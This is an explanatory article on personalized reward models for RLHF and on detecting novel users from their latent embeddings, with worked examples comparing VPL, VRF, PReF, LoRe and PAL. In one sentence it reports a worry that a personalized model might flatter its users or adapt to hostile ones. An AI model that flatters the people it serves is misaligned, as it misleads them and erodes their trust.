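# Detecting new kinds of user in the latent space of personalized reward models

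## What is a personalized reward model, and what makes a user new to it?

A reward model is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for how good the response is. Developers of large language models train it on people's choices between responses, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A personalized reward model scores responses for a particular user instead of an average rater. It infers a short vector of numbers, the user embedding, from a few of that person's choices and uses it to predict what they will prefer. Eventually, the model will encounter a user whose tastes resemble nobody's in the training data. Its predictions for that user may be worthless, so developers would like to detect such cases, and the embedding is an obvious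 place to look.

### Learning a reward from choices

The raw material is the pairwise comparison: a person sees responses A and B to the same prompt and picks one. Nearly all reward models connect such picks to rewards through the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians who published it in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two responses, the probability that the person picks A is

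$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}.$$

When two options have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being picked. If one reward is higher by 1, that option's chance rises to 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Training searches for the reward function that makes the recorded picks as probable as possible. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that only the gap matters, so rewards of 100 and 50 predict the same choices as rewards of 50 and 0.

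The formula assumes that everyone has the same reward, though a person may sometimes pick the worse answer. According to *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026), a single Bradley-Terry fit treats differences between users as noise around a shared ranking.

### One reward for people who disagree

In a made-up population, users care about two features of an answer, brevity and warmth. The training data contains four types of user in equal numbers, and each type's reward is a weighted sum of the two features. The weights are (2, 0) for people who like short answers, (−2, 0) for those who like long ones, (0, 2) for those who like warmth and (0, −2) for those who like a cool, businesslike tone.

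Suppose all four types of user compare two equally warm answers, one of them a unit briefer than the other. The first type picks the shorter answer 88% of the time, the second type picks it 12% of the time, and the other two choose at random. Pooled across the four types, the shorter answer is picked 50% of the time. A single reward fitted to these choices therefore puts a weight of zero on brevity, and the same calculation gives a weight of zero on warmth. It cannot rank any answer above any other, although every person in the data has a strong preference.

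A single reward also fails when the groups differ in size. With only the two brevity types, split 60 to 40, people pick the shorter answer 58% of the time, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.3. The fitted reward then favors short answers only slightly, which matches no one in the population. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) give a starker example, a question on which 51% of users prefer one response and 49% the other. Always giving the majority's response leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, and alternating between the two in proportion leaves everyone unhappy about half the time.

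Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. "Averaging" is therefore a slightly loose word, because how much people care does not count as it would in an average of their utilities. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose including the information has a utility of 10 for the poorest fifth of users and −1 for everyone else. Average utility favours including it (2 − 0.8 = 1.2), but four in five users prefer to leave it out, so the reward model scores leaving it out higher. More data of the same sort would not help, since the fit converges to the Borda ranking even with infinitely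 many samples, as Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) note in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*.

Pooled comparisons can also hide what sort of population produced them. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) construct two groups of people who rank six language models, *a* to *f*. In the first group, 60% rank the models in alphabetical order and 40% in reverse. The second group has ten equal factions, each with a different ranking and with *a*, *b* or *c* as its favourite. The two groups split identically on every pair, so they produce the same Bradley-Terry ranking, with *a*, *b* and *c* at the top. Those three models include everyone's favourite in the second group, but they are the three that 40% of the first group rank lowest. Telling the groups apart requires a record of which choices came from the same person.

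### A reward with a user in it

A personalized reward model uses that record. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula and adds the user embedding as an input, so that the reward of response y to prompt x for a user with embedding z is r(x, y, z). In a common version, which Barreto and colleagues adopt, the reward is a weighted sum of shared features:

$$r_h(x, y) = \langle \phi(x, y), w_h \rangle.$$

All users share the features φ, and only the weights $w_h$ are specific to user h. In the example, φ is the pair (brevity, warmth) and the weights are the user's embedding. Real models learn their features from data instead of being given named ones like brevity.

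Personalization can improve accuracy substantially when users disagree. Poddar and colleagues simulated two users, one who chooses the more helpful response and one who chooses the more honest, and kept only the pairs on which they disagreed. A single reward model can match only one of the two users on each pair, so its expected accuracy is at most about 50%, and it scored 49.8%. Their personalized method, Variational Preference Learning (VPL), scored 74.8%. This dataset favors personalization because it was built to contain only disagreements. Results on less curated data are mixed. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, cites work in which models without personalization often match or beat personalized ones. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) offers a useful check: it predicts a user's choices once with that user's own fitted reward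 and once with a randomly chosen other user's. If both predict equally well, the embedding holds no information specific to the user, and a novelty detector cannot use it to identify new kinds of user.

A few choices cannot determine a user's embedding exactly, so VPL and its successors use a distribution over embeddings. The prior is the distribution before the user has chosen anything, so it describes users in general. The posterior is the distribution after the model has processed the user's reference set, the few labelled comparisons the user supplies.

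In the example, the prior gives each of the four types a probability of 25%. Suppose a user then picks the shorter of two equally warm answers that are a unit apart in brevity. The probability of the type (2, 0) rises to 44% and that of its opposite falls to 6%, while the two warmth types stay at 25% each. After three such picks, the probability of (2, 0) is 73%. A comparison on which all types agree would leave the probabilities unchanged. VPL replaces the four points with a bell curve. The curve's centre is the best guess at the user's embedding, and its width, the posterior spread, measures how uncertain that guess is. An encoder, a network trained for this purpose, produces the curve from the reference set. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes a similar design. Its encoder infers a distribution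 for an unseen user in a single pass, and the user's weights on a set of shared reward functions are derived from that distribution.

Whatever the user does, the four probabilities in the example add up to 100%. There is no fifth entry for "none of these".

### Who counts as new

Researchers and developers use "new user" for people in quite different situations, and a detector that works for one may be useless for another.

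The mildest case is a user who was absent from the training data but whose tastes were well represented in it, such as another person who prefers short answers. This user is unseen but not novel. Many published tests of "unseen users" may contain few users of any other kind. For instance, *One Adapts to Any* (2026) splits the annotators of each of two existing datasets in half, trains on one half, and adapts to the other. The people in the second half are new to the model, but such a split doesn't establish that their tastes are new.

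Another kind of new user has a new mixture of known tastes. Someone with weights (1.4, 1.4) wants answers that are both brief and warm, which none of the four training types does. This user is new because their reward function matches no type in the data, but the model has both features it needs and can in principle predict their choices well. Barreto and colleagues test this case on a larger scale. Their simulated users each like or dislike every one of 13 features, which gives 2¹³ = 8,192 possible users, and they hold out 500 for evaluation. A held-out user can have a combination of tastes that no training rater had, but none cares about a feature outside those 13.

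The hard case is the fourteenth feature, which in the example belongs to a newcomer who cares only about whether an answer cites its sources. Whether an answer cites sources is unrelated to how short or warm it is, so no setting of the weights on brevity and warmth describes this person's preferences.

Kang's theory helps to explain why training does not prepare a model for her. His central condition is that the weights of the training users must between them span every reward direction that can change which response is best. With it, the total shortfall in the quality of the recommended responses stays bounded however long the system runs. Without it, the shortfall grows at least logarithmically for a broad class of learning methods. The condition rests on a matrix, the average over users of each weight vector multiplied by its own transpose. With citations added as a third feature, the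 four types give

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_h w_h w_h^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The zero in the corner means that a model that represents citations badly fits the training choices exactly as well as one that represents them perfectly. Kang's theorems cover a fixed set of users, and the error does no harm as long as none of them cares about citations. It matters once the newcomer arrives, and fitting new weights to her choices will not repair it if the feature is missing. Barreto and colleagues saw something similar. They took a reward model trained without distinguishing its raters and refitted only its last layer to each held-out user, and it did no better than the model with no adaptation.

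A new user can also be the exact opposite of a known type. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) create such users by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in every pair of a real reference set. In the four-type example, the types come in opposite pairs, so the training data already includes each type's opposite. But if the users who prefer long answers were removed from that data, the next such user would be new. The model would have learned the feature that matters to this user, length, but only from users with the opposite preference.

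The last case is a user who clicks at random. This user is unusual but not new, because they have no taste to learn and so add no new type to the training data. Other users are careless only some of the time. Poddar and colleagues flipped a share of the labels in their simulated users' reference sets and found that VPL still outperformed the other methods with 25% flipped. At 50%, the reference set carries no information about the user, and VPL did no better than an ordinary shared reward model.

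The random clicker matters because it can be hard to distinguish from the citation-lover. When any pair of answers is described only by brevity and warmth, both users pick the first answer half the time. Any score computed from those two features and the choices alone will therefore have the same distribution for both. A real encoder reads some representation of the whole text, so its input may include the information about citations, but the embedding may or may not retain it.

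These cases assume that a person has one fixed set of tastes, but someone who likes short answers about cooking may want long ones about tax. Haghtalab and colleagues account for this by treating the task as part of the user's type. A familiar user with an unfamiliar task can then look like a new user.

### The suggestion, and how to judge a detector

The proposal to use the embedding this way goes back at least to one sentence in an appendix on social impact in the VPL paper. Poddar and colleagues worried that a personalized model might flatter its users or adapt to hostile ones, and they asked how a system could tell when to fall back on more universal values. They wrote that the distribution over users "could allow us to identify low probability or rare behavior", but they did not test this. Their experiments on the posterior concern choosing which questions to ask a user so that fewer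 are needed.

"Low probability" can mean that the user's embedding might lie far from those of the training users, or that the posterior might stay wide because no embedding fits the user's choices. Either the distance or the width can serve as a novelty score, a number that should be higher for novel users. A third possible score is how badly the model predicts the user's choices, which doesn't require measuring distance or width in the latent space.

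A detector flags every user whose score is above a chosen threshold. The detection rate is the share of novel users it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of users of known types it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and cannot reduce either, so a detection rate means very little without the false-alarm rate.

Researchers often summarize performance across all thresholds with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen novel user scores higher than a randomly chosen known one, with ties counting half. Suppose four known users score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two novel users score 2.5 and 5. The novel user scores higher in 6 of the 8 possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. A threshold of 4.5 catches one of the two novel users with no false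 alarms, and a threshold of 2.2 catches both but also flags half the known users. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and one well below 0.5 means that novel users tend to score lower than known ones.

An AUROC measures how well a score separates two particular groups. The same score could have an AUROC of 0.95 for mirror-image users and 0.5, which is chance, for the citation-lover, and averaging the two would hide the failure. Random clickers need a separate test, because a detector that flags both them and the citation-lover is detecting users who are hard to predict, not just those with new tastes.

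## How does the model place a user from a few choices?

With only four types of user, Bayes' rule gives the exact probability of each type, using a sum over the types. Real embeddings can take any value along dozens or hundreds of dimensions, so the sum becomes an integral that nobody can compute exactly. Personalized reward models avoid the integral in two ways. Encoder models use a network trained to estimate the posterior from the reference set in a single pass. Fitted models search for the one set of weights that best explains the user's choices. The difference matters for novelty detection because a score based on posterior spread can't be used with a model that returns only a single point, as several well-known ones do.

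### VPL: a network that outputs a posterior

The encoder approach began with VPL (Poddar et al., 2024). VPL first runs every prompt and response through a frozen language model and keeps the model's internal vector at the last token. A two-layer network, the pair encoder, takes the vectors for the two responses in a comparison, the chosen one first, and returns one vector for the comparison. A self-attention layer then combines these vectors across the reference set. It computes each comparison's weight from the vectors themselves, so a revealing choice can count for more than one that nearly everybody would make. The result is a mean and a standard deviation for each dimension of the embedding z, which together define a Gaussian (a bell curve). To score a response, the model draws a z from this Gaussian, attaches it to the vector for the prompt and response, and passes both through a final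 network that outputs the reward r(x, y, z).

The embedding has 512 dimensions when the language model is GPT-2 and 1,024 when it is Llama 2 7B, but a reference set holds only about eight comparisons. A user can answer eight two-option comparisons in 2⁸ = 256 ways, so for any fixed set of eight, the encoder can produce at most 256 different curves, regardless of the number of dimensions. Two users who give the same eight answers get the same curve, even if they would disagree on all other comparisons.

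Training adjusts the encoder and the reward network together. Write C for a user's reference set, q(z | C) for the curve that the encoder outputs, p(z) for the prior, and y⁺ and y⁻ for the chosen and rejected responses. The quantity to maximize is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid C)}\Big[\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+, z) - r(x, y^-, z)\big)\Big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid C)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

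The first term is high when embeddings drawn from the curve predict the user's choices well. The second is a strength β, set by the developer, times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the curve has moved from the prior. With β = 1, the expression is a lower bound on the logarithm of the integral that nobody can compute, so maximizing it makes sense.

If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension, a curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ adds ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) to the KL term for each dimension. A curve identical to the prior adds nothing. Moving the mean to 2 adds 2.0, and narrowing the standard deviation to 0.1 while leaving the mean at 0 adds 1.8. The term therefore penalizes both placing a user far from the centre and placing them precisely. Training moves or narrows the curve only where this improves the predictions by more than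 the penalty. If it never does, the encoder returns the prior regardless of the user's choices, a failure called posterior collapse.

β varies a lot in practice. In their simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues varied it between 0 and 1 during training and let the model learn the prior's mean and width. They used 0.0001 for a small artificial dataset about pets, and zero for the larger language datasets, including the helpfulness-against-honesty test. Setting β to zero removes the KL term, so nothing in the objective keeps the curve's width close to the prior's. Random draws of z mostly add noise to the predictions, so training favors a narrower curve. The learned width may still differ from user to user, but the curve isn't a posterior in the sense of Bayes' rule.

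The encoder also places a new user by applying the mapping that worked for the training users, rather than running a separate calculation for that person. During training, Poddar and colleagues pair each comparison with four or eight different reference sets from the same person, so that the encoder learns to produce a usable curve from whichever choices it receives. If a new user's pattern of choices doesn't resemble any training user's, both the centre and the width of the curve are extrapolations.

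Later work suggests that this mapping makes poor use of extra choices. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, found that VPL's embeddings hardly changed when new users' reference sets included more comparisons. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, found that VPL's performance rose slightly between 5 and 10 answers and then stayed level up to 20. Both groups trained VPL themselves to compare it with their own methods, so their implementations may explain some of these results.

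Implementations also differ in how they use the spread. Poddar and colleagues still draw z from the curve at test time. The version of VPL in *SynthesizeMe!* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) sets the variance to zero at evaluation, so each user is placed at the mean. A detector that took the spread from that version in evaluation mode would get a spread of zero for every user.

### VRF: one curve for each comparison

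*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) introduces Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), which keeps the Gaussian encoder but replaces the self-attention layer with a formula. The formula makes it much easier to see where a user's position comes from.

For each comparison, VRF takes the language model's vectors for the chosen and rejected responses and computes their average and their difference. The average captures what the two responses have in common, and the difference captures the direction of the choice. A two-layer network turns these into a separate bell curve for that comparison, with a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ in each of 64 dimensions. The model then multiplies the curves together. The product of Gaussians is, after rescaling, another Gaussian, whose mean and variance are

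$$\mu_u = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i / \sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \sigma_u^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}.$$

Both formulas apply to each dimension separately. The precision of comparison i is 1/σᵢ². The user's mean is the average of the comparisons' means, weighted by precision, and the user's precision is the sum of the comparisons' precisions.

Take a latent space with just two dimensions, brevity and warmth, and a user with three comparisons. She first picks a much shorter answer over an equally warm one, then a slightly shorter one, and finally a warmer answer that is also longer. Suppose the encoder returns these curves:

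| Comparison | Brevity: mean | Brevity: variance | Brevity: precision | Warmth: mean | Warmth: variance | Warmth: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much shorter | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Slightly shorter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Warmer but longer | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Product** | **1** | **0.25** | **4** | **1** | **0.5** | **2** |

On the brevity dimension, the precisions add up to 4, which gives a variance of 1/4. The mean is (2 × 2 + 1 × 1 − 1 × 1)/4 = 1, compared with 0.67 for a plain average. On the warmth dimension, the first two comparisons carry little information, so their precisions are low, and the third raises the mean to 2/2 = 1. The model therefore places the user at (1, 1) and is more certain about her taste for brevity than for warmth. The formula for the variance doesn't include the means, so each added comparison narrows the curve whichever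 answer the user picked.

The precision weighting has little effect on accuracy. On simulated users with very diverse tastes, the VRF paper reports 95.3% accuracy with the product formula and 94.9% with a plain average.

The user's curve does not feed into the reward directly. VRF also learns K shared bases, typically 8 or 12. Each basis has its own bell curve in the latent space and its own basis reward φₖ. The model measures how far the user's curve is from each basis with the squared 2-Wasserstein distance, which compares both the centres and the widths of two curves, and converts the distances into weights:

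$$W_k^2 = \frac{1}{D}\Big(\|\mu_u - \mu_k\|^2 + \|\sigma_u - \sigma_k\|^2\Big), \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{-W_k^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-W_j^2/\tau}}.$$

D is the number of dimensions, and τ is a temperature that controls how sharply the weights concentrate on the nearest basis. The second formula, a softmax, makes all the weights positive and sum to 1. The user's reward is the weighted sum of the basis rewards.

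In this example, there is one basis at each of the four types from before, (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2), with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both dimensions, and τ is 1. The user at (1, 1) has a squared distance of 1.02 to the short-answer and warm-answer bases and 5.02 to the other two. Her weights are 49% on each of the near bases and 1% on each of the far ones. If each basis reward matches its type, her combined reward puts a weight of 0.96 on both brevity and warmth, so the model can represent this new mixture of known tastes.

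If the user moves out to (10, 10), her squared distance to the nearest basis rises from about 1 to about 82, but her weights barely change, with 50% on each of the same two bases and almost nothing on the others. The softmax depends only on the differences between distances, so the weights don't show that she is far from every basis. A detector that relies on distance has to use the distances before the softmax is applied. The user's spread also has no effect on the weights when all bases have equal widths, as they do here, because it adds the same amount to every distance.

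VRF has another variance, which is easy to confuse with the spread. During training, the model looks at how much the bases disagree about a particular pair of responses. Let μ_Δ be the weighted average of the reward differences under the K bases and σ_Δ² their weighted variance. VRF then predicts the user's choice with probability

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu_\Delta}{\sqrt{1 + \pi \sigma_\Delta^2/8}}\right).$$

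VRF's predicted probability gets closer to 50% as the bases disagree more. For the user at (1, 1) and two equally warm answers that differ by one unit in brevity, μ_Δ is 0.96 and σ_Δ² is 1.07. The ordinary Bradley-Terry formula would give the shorter answer a 72% chance of being chosen, and VRF gives it 69%. When all the weight is on one basis, σ_Δ² is zero, even if that basis describes the user badly.

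VRF's objective also has a KL term, but its prior is a mixture with K peaks, one at each basis, instead of VPL's single peak. A user can therefore be placed near any basis without a large penalty. This KL term has no simple formula, so the model estimates it from five random draws. Another term pushes bases apart when they get too close. The mixture matters more than the product formula. Replacing the mixture with a single standard Gaussian lowered accuracy on the same simulated users from 95.3% to 91.7%.

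### Fitting the weights directly

Fitted models do without an encoder. Their training data consists of many users' comparisons, and training learns the basis rewards and every training user's weights at the same time. In the form that Bose and colleagues use for their model, LoRe, this means finding

$$\max_{\phi,\, w_1, \dots, w_n} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{|D_i|} \sum_{(x, y^+, y^-) \in D_i} \log \sigma\Big(w_i^\top \big[\phi(x, y^+) - \phi(x, y^-)\big]\Big),$$

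where Dᵢ is the set of comparisons from user i. Dividing by its size stops users with many comparisons from dominating the fit. When a new user arrives, the basis rewards φ stay fixed and only that user's weights need fitting, from the reference set alone. Three groups arrived at nearly the same design independently, as Barreto and colleagues acknowledge. Their models differ mainly in which weights they allow, and this has a large effect on where an unusual user ends up.

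Barreto and colleagues let a user's weights take any values. Their reward-feature model is a language model, Gemma 1.1 2B, with its last layer replaced by one output per feature, for example 32. With the features frozen, finding a new user's weights is logistic regression, a standard problem with no local optima worse than the best solution.

However, the best weights can be infinite. Suppose a user sees three pairs of equally warm answers, each pair a unit apart in brevity, and picks the shorter answer every time. A brevity weight of 1 gives the three picks a probability of 39%, a weight of 2 gives 68%, and a weight of 4 gives 95%. The probability keeps rising as the weight grows, so without a penalty on large weights, the search never reaches a best value, and the weight it reports depends on when it stops. Such a user could look extreme even if their tastes are ordinary.

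The method of Shenfeld and colleagues, called PReF (Personalization via Reward Factorization), adds the missing penalty. For a new user with weights λ, it maximizes

$$\sum_s \log \sigma\big(\lambda^\top \Delta\phi_s\big) - \frac{\beta}{2}\|\lambda\|^2,$$

where Δφₛ is the difference between the features of the chosen and rejected responses in comparison s. (The paper prints a plus sign before the penalty, but a quantity to be maximized needs a minus.) The penalty acts like a Gaussian prior centred on zero with variance 1/β. For the user with three short picks, β = 1 gives a brevity weight of 0.88 and β = 0.1 gives 2.4. The same choices can thus put the same person in quite different places, depending on a number that the developer chose.

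Shenfeld and colleagues also had to deal with a more basic ambiguity, which is that different user weights can produce the same predictions. Multiplying everyone's warmth weight by 10 and dividing the warmth feature by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but increases the distance between the warm and cool types from 4 to 40. More generally, any invertible matrix can transform the users' weights without changing the predictions, as long as its inverse transforms the features. PReF limits this freedom by penalizing long user vectors during training too. It also starts from a singular value decomposition, a standard method that breaks the table of users' picks into a few dominant patterns. This makes training runs more consistent, but distances between users still depend on how a particular run scaled its features.

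PReF's answer is a point, but it comes with a measure of uncertainty. The method looks at how sharply the objective curves around the best weights λ̂. A sharp peak means that small changes to the weights would explain the choices much worse. The curvature is the matrix

$$H = \sum_s \sigma'\big(\hat\lambda^\top \Delta\phi_s\big)\, \Delta\phi_s \Delta\phi_s^\top + \beta I,$$

where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function and I is the identity matrix. PReF's confidence set contains every λ for which (λ − λ̂)ᵀH(λ − λ̂) is at most ζ², where ζ sets the overall size. This set is an ellipse in two dimensions and an ellipsoid in more.

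With β = 1, each of the three short picks adds about 0.21 to the curvature for brevity, raising it from 1 to 1.62. The curvature for warmth stays at 1 because none of the picks tested it. The ellipse is therefore about 21% narrower along brevity than along warmth. PReF uses this shape to choose the next question.

Unlike the spread of an encoder, the confidence set has a mathematical guarantee that it contains the user's true weights with a chosen probability. The guarantee assumes that some combination of the basis rewards describes the user exactly. If the model has no feature for citations, no combination does this for the newcomer who cares only about citations. The guarantee is also very loose. The bound on ζ grows exponentially with the number of basis rewards, and with six of them the exponential factor alone is about 400. Shenfeld and colleagues point out that their choice of questions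 does not depend on this factor, but a detector with a fixed threshold on the size of the set would be harder to justify.

LoRe instead prevents large weights by requiring every weight to be zero or positive and all weights to add up to 1, but this makes some users impossible to represent. Suppose LoRe has learned two basis rewards, one for short answers and one for warm ones, and a new user always picks the longer of two equally warm answers. Without the constraint, a negative weight on brevity would describe this user well. The best LoRe can do is put a weight of 0 on brevity and 1 on warmth. The user then gets the same weights as someone who loves warm answers, and the model predicts these choices no better than chance. LoRe can avoid the problem if it learns a basis reward for long answers, which requires training users who like them.

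PAL, a pluralistic alignment method that Chen and colleagues published in 2024, also uses positive weights that add up to 1, but it mixes prototypes instead of rewards. As Bose and colleagues describe it, PAL learns a small set of prototype points, the columns of a matrix Q, and represents each user by an ideal point Qw, a weighted average of the prototypes. A response scores higher the closer it lies to this point:

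$$r(x, y) = -\big\|f(e(x, y)) - f(Qw)\big\|^2.$$

Here e(x, y) is a frozen language model's vector for the prompt and response, and f is a small learned network. An ideal point can represent a preference for moderation. If one dimension of the space were length, a user could prefer answers of about 150 words to both shorter and longer ones, whereas a reward that is linear in length can only favour one extreme. A second version of PAL makes the ideal point depend on the prompt and replaces the distance with an inner product. Bose and colleagues note that this version is a special case of LoRe's formula. In both versions, a new user's weights can only mix the prototypes learned in training.

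Fitting takes longer than encoding. The VRF paper reports 83 to 114 milliseconds per new user for PAL, LoRe and PReF, compared with 0.6 for VRF and 0.2 for VPL, not counting the language model's pass over the reference set. But fitting adjusts the weights to this particular user's choices and directly measures how well the best available weights explain them. When an encoder predicts poorly, it may be because no embedding suits the user or because the encoder missed one that does.

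### What a detector has to work with

The table lists what each model returns for a new user. "None" in the last column means that the published method does not compute a spread. A developer could calculate the curvature for the reward-feature model, as PReF does, if a penalty keeps the weights finite. This is harder for LoRe and PAL because the best weights often include zeros, and an ellipse around them would cover negative weights, which neither model allows.

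| Model | How it places a new user | Point or distribution | Limits on the weights | Spread at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPL (2024) | Encoder, one pass | Gaussian over the embedding | No basis weights; the embedding can take any value | Yes, but zero in the *SynthesizeMe!* version |
| VRF (2026) | Encoder, one pass, then matching to shared bases | Gaussian over the embedding, then a single set of weights | Positive, adding up to 1 | Yes, before the matching step |
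| PReF (2025) | Logistic regression with a penalty | Point | Free, but the penalty discourages large values | Yes, from the confidence set |
| Reward features (2025) | Logistic regression | Point | Free | None |
| LoRe (2025) | Constrained fit | Point | Zero or positive, adding up to 1 | None |
| PAL (2024) | Constrained fit of prototype weights | Point | Zero or positive, adding up to 1 | None |

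## Does an unusual user land far from the training users?

A user with an extreme or rare version of a familiar taste often lands far from the training users, but a user whose taste the model has no feature for often doesn't, and may land closer to the centre than any of them. Mahalanobis distance is a standard measure of how unusual a point is, and in the running example, the newcomer who cares only about citations scores lower on it than every training user.

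### Three distance scores

Each score needs one point per user. For a fitted model, the point is the user's weights, and for an encoder it is normally the mean of the curve. Let z be the new user's point and z₁, …, zₙ the training users' points.

Mahalanobis distance uses the training users' mean m and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much they vary in each direction and which traits go together:

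$$D^2(z) = (z - m)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - m).$$

Dividing by the covariance measures distance relative to how much people ordinarily differ. Suppose brevity weights have a standard deviation of 3 and warmth weights have one of 0.5. Someone 1.5 above average on brevity is only half a standard deviation out, but someone 1.5 above average on warmth is three standard deviations out. The scaling problem in fitted models also doesn't affect the score, since multiplying everyone's warmth weight by 10 leaves D² unchanged.

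However, Σ is hard to estimate when the embedding has many dimensions. With 1,024 dimensions, Σ has 524,800 distinct entries, and its estimate has no inverse if there are 1,024 or fewer training users. A developer then has to reduce the number of dimensions or add a constant to the diagonal, and the score depends on that choice.

The nearest-neighbour score is the average distance to the k closest training users, whose set is N_k(z):

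$$d_k(z) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in N_k(z)} \|z - z_i\|.$$

This measure makes no assumption about the shape of the population, so it can detect a user in an empty region between groups. But stretching one axis of the latent space changes the measure's value, even when every prediction stays the same.

The last option is a density score, −log p(z), where p is a distribution over users. If p is a single Gaussian with mean m and covariance Σ, the score equals D²/2 plus a constant, so it ranks users the same way as the Mahalanobis distance D. If p is a mixture of several Gaussians, as in VRF's prior, the score can also be high in the gaps between them.

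### The newcomer in the middle

The four training types are at (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2), with equal numbers of users in each. Their mean is (0, 0) and the variance is 2 in each dimension, so every training user has D² = 4/2 = 2.

The newcomer ignores both brevity and warmth. If citations are unrelated to either, the weights that best fit her choices over many comparisons are (0, 0), so her D² is 0. A detector that flags high values would flag every training user before her, giving it an AUROC of 0, the worst possible. The density score does no better with a single Gaussian, because under a standard Gaussian centred on zero, the density at her position is 7.4 times the density at any of the four types.

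The nearest-neighbour score correctly identifies her as unusual, because her nearest training user is 2 away, while each training user has others of the same type at distance 0. A mixture can too if its components are narrow enough. With one component per type and a standard deviation of 0.5, the density at the centre is about 745 times lower than at a type. At a standard deviation of 1 it is only 1.9 times lower, and at 1.5 the centre is denser than the types. Training sets these widths to predict preferences well, which doesn't guarantee low density between groups.

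The gap in the middle also depends on the assumption that every user in the example has strong preferences. Real populations include people who don't much care how long or how warm an answer is. If 50 of 1,000 training users have weights near (0, 0), the newcomer's nearest-neighbour score with k = 10 falls from 2 to almost 0.

Users who have given little feedback also end up in the middle. With PReF's penalty at β = 1, the user who picked the shorter of two equally warm answers three times out of three got a brevity weight of 0.88, while picking it only twice gives 0.29. The newcomer chooses at random on such pairs, so 75% of the time she lands at ±0.29, and otherwise at ±0.88. The two warmth types also don't care about brevity, so their weights follow the same distribution. Until these users compare answers that differ in warmth, no score computed from their positions can distinguish the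 three.

Comparing short histories with long ones creates the opposite error. A new user of the short-answer type lands at 0.88 after three picks, 1.12 away from established users of the same type, who are at 2. This distance reflects how little data the model has about the new user. A fair test would compute the training users' positions from reference sets of the same size as the new user's, preferably with the same questions.

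### What happens to a taste the model cannot represent

The newcomer's position at the centre is a special case of a more general effect. When a model lacks a feature, it explains the user's choices as well as it can with the features it has. Statisticians call the resulting error omitted-variable bias. For a model fitted by least squares, the fitted weights are

$$\hat w = w_{\text{known}} + A\, w_{\text{missing}}, \qquad A = \mathrm{Cov}(\Delta\phi)^{-1}\, \mathrm{Cov}(\Delta\phi, \Delta m),$$

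where Δφ is the difference between two responses on the known features and Δm the difference on the missing one. The matrix A holds the part of the missing feature that the known ones can stand in for. The rest has no effect on the user's position, because no direction in the latent space corresponds to it.

When citations are unrelated to brevity and warmth, A is zero and the newcomer lands at the centre. In practice, answers that cite sources tend to be longer. Suppose that each pair has one answer that cites sources and one that doesn't, and that both are equally warm. The citing answer is a unit longer in 90% of pairs and a unit shorter in the rest. With a citation weight of 2, the newcomer picks the citing answer 88% of the time and therefore the longer answer 80% of the time. The model gives her a brevity weight of −1.4. This makes her look like a member of the long-answer type with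 a slightly weaker preference than usual, and the model will offer her long answers whether or not they cite anything. If citing answers were always longer, she would land exactly on that type.

The least-squares formula would put her at −1.6. The Bradley-Terry fit gives −1.4 because a missing feature also makes choices look noisier, which shrinks the weights. The same shrinkage affects people whose tastes are only partly new. When brevity and citations are unrelated, someone with a weight of 2 on each picks the shorter of two answers 74% of the time, instead of the 88% expected from the brevity weight alone. The model places this person at about (1.05, 0), well inside the ring of training users, so the taste for citations lowers the Mahalanobis distance.

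| User | Fitted position | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Distance to nearest training user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any known type | e.g. (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Citations only, unrelated to length | (0, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| Citations only, citing answers usually longer | (−1.4, 0) | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Citations and brevity | (1.05, 0) | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Brief and warm | (1.4, 1.4) | 1.96 | 1.5 |
| Strongly brief and strongly warm | (2, 2) | 4 | 2 |
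| Extremely brief | (4, 0) | 8 | 2 |

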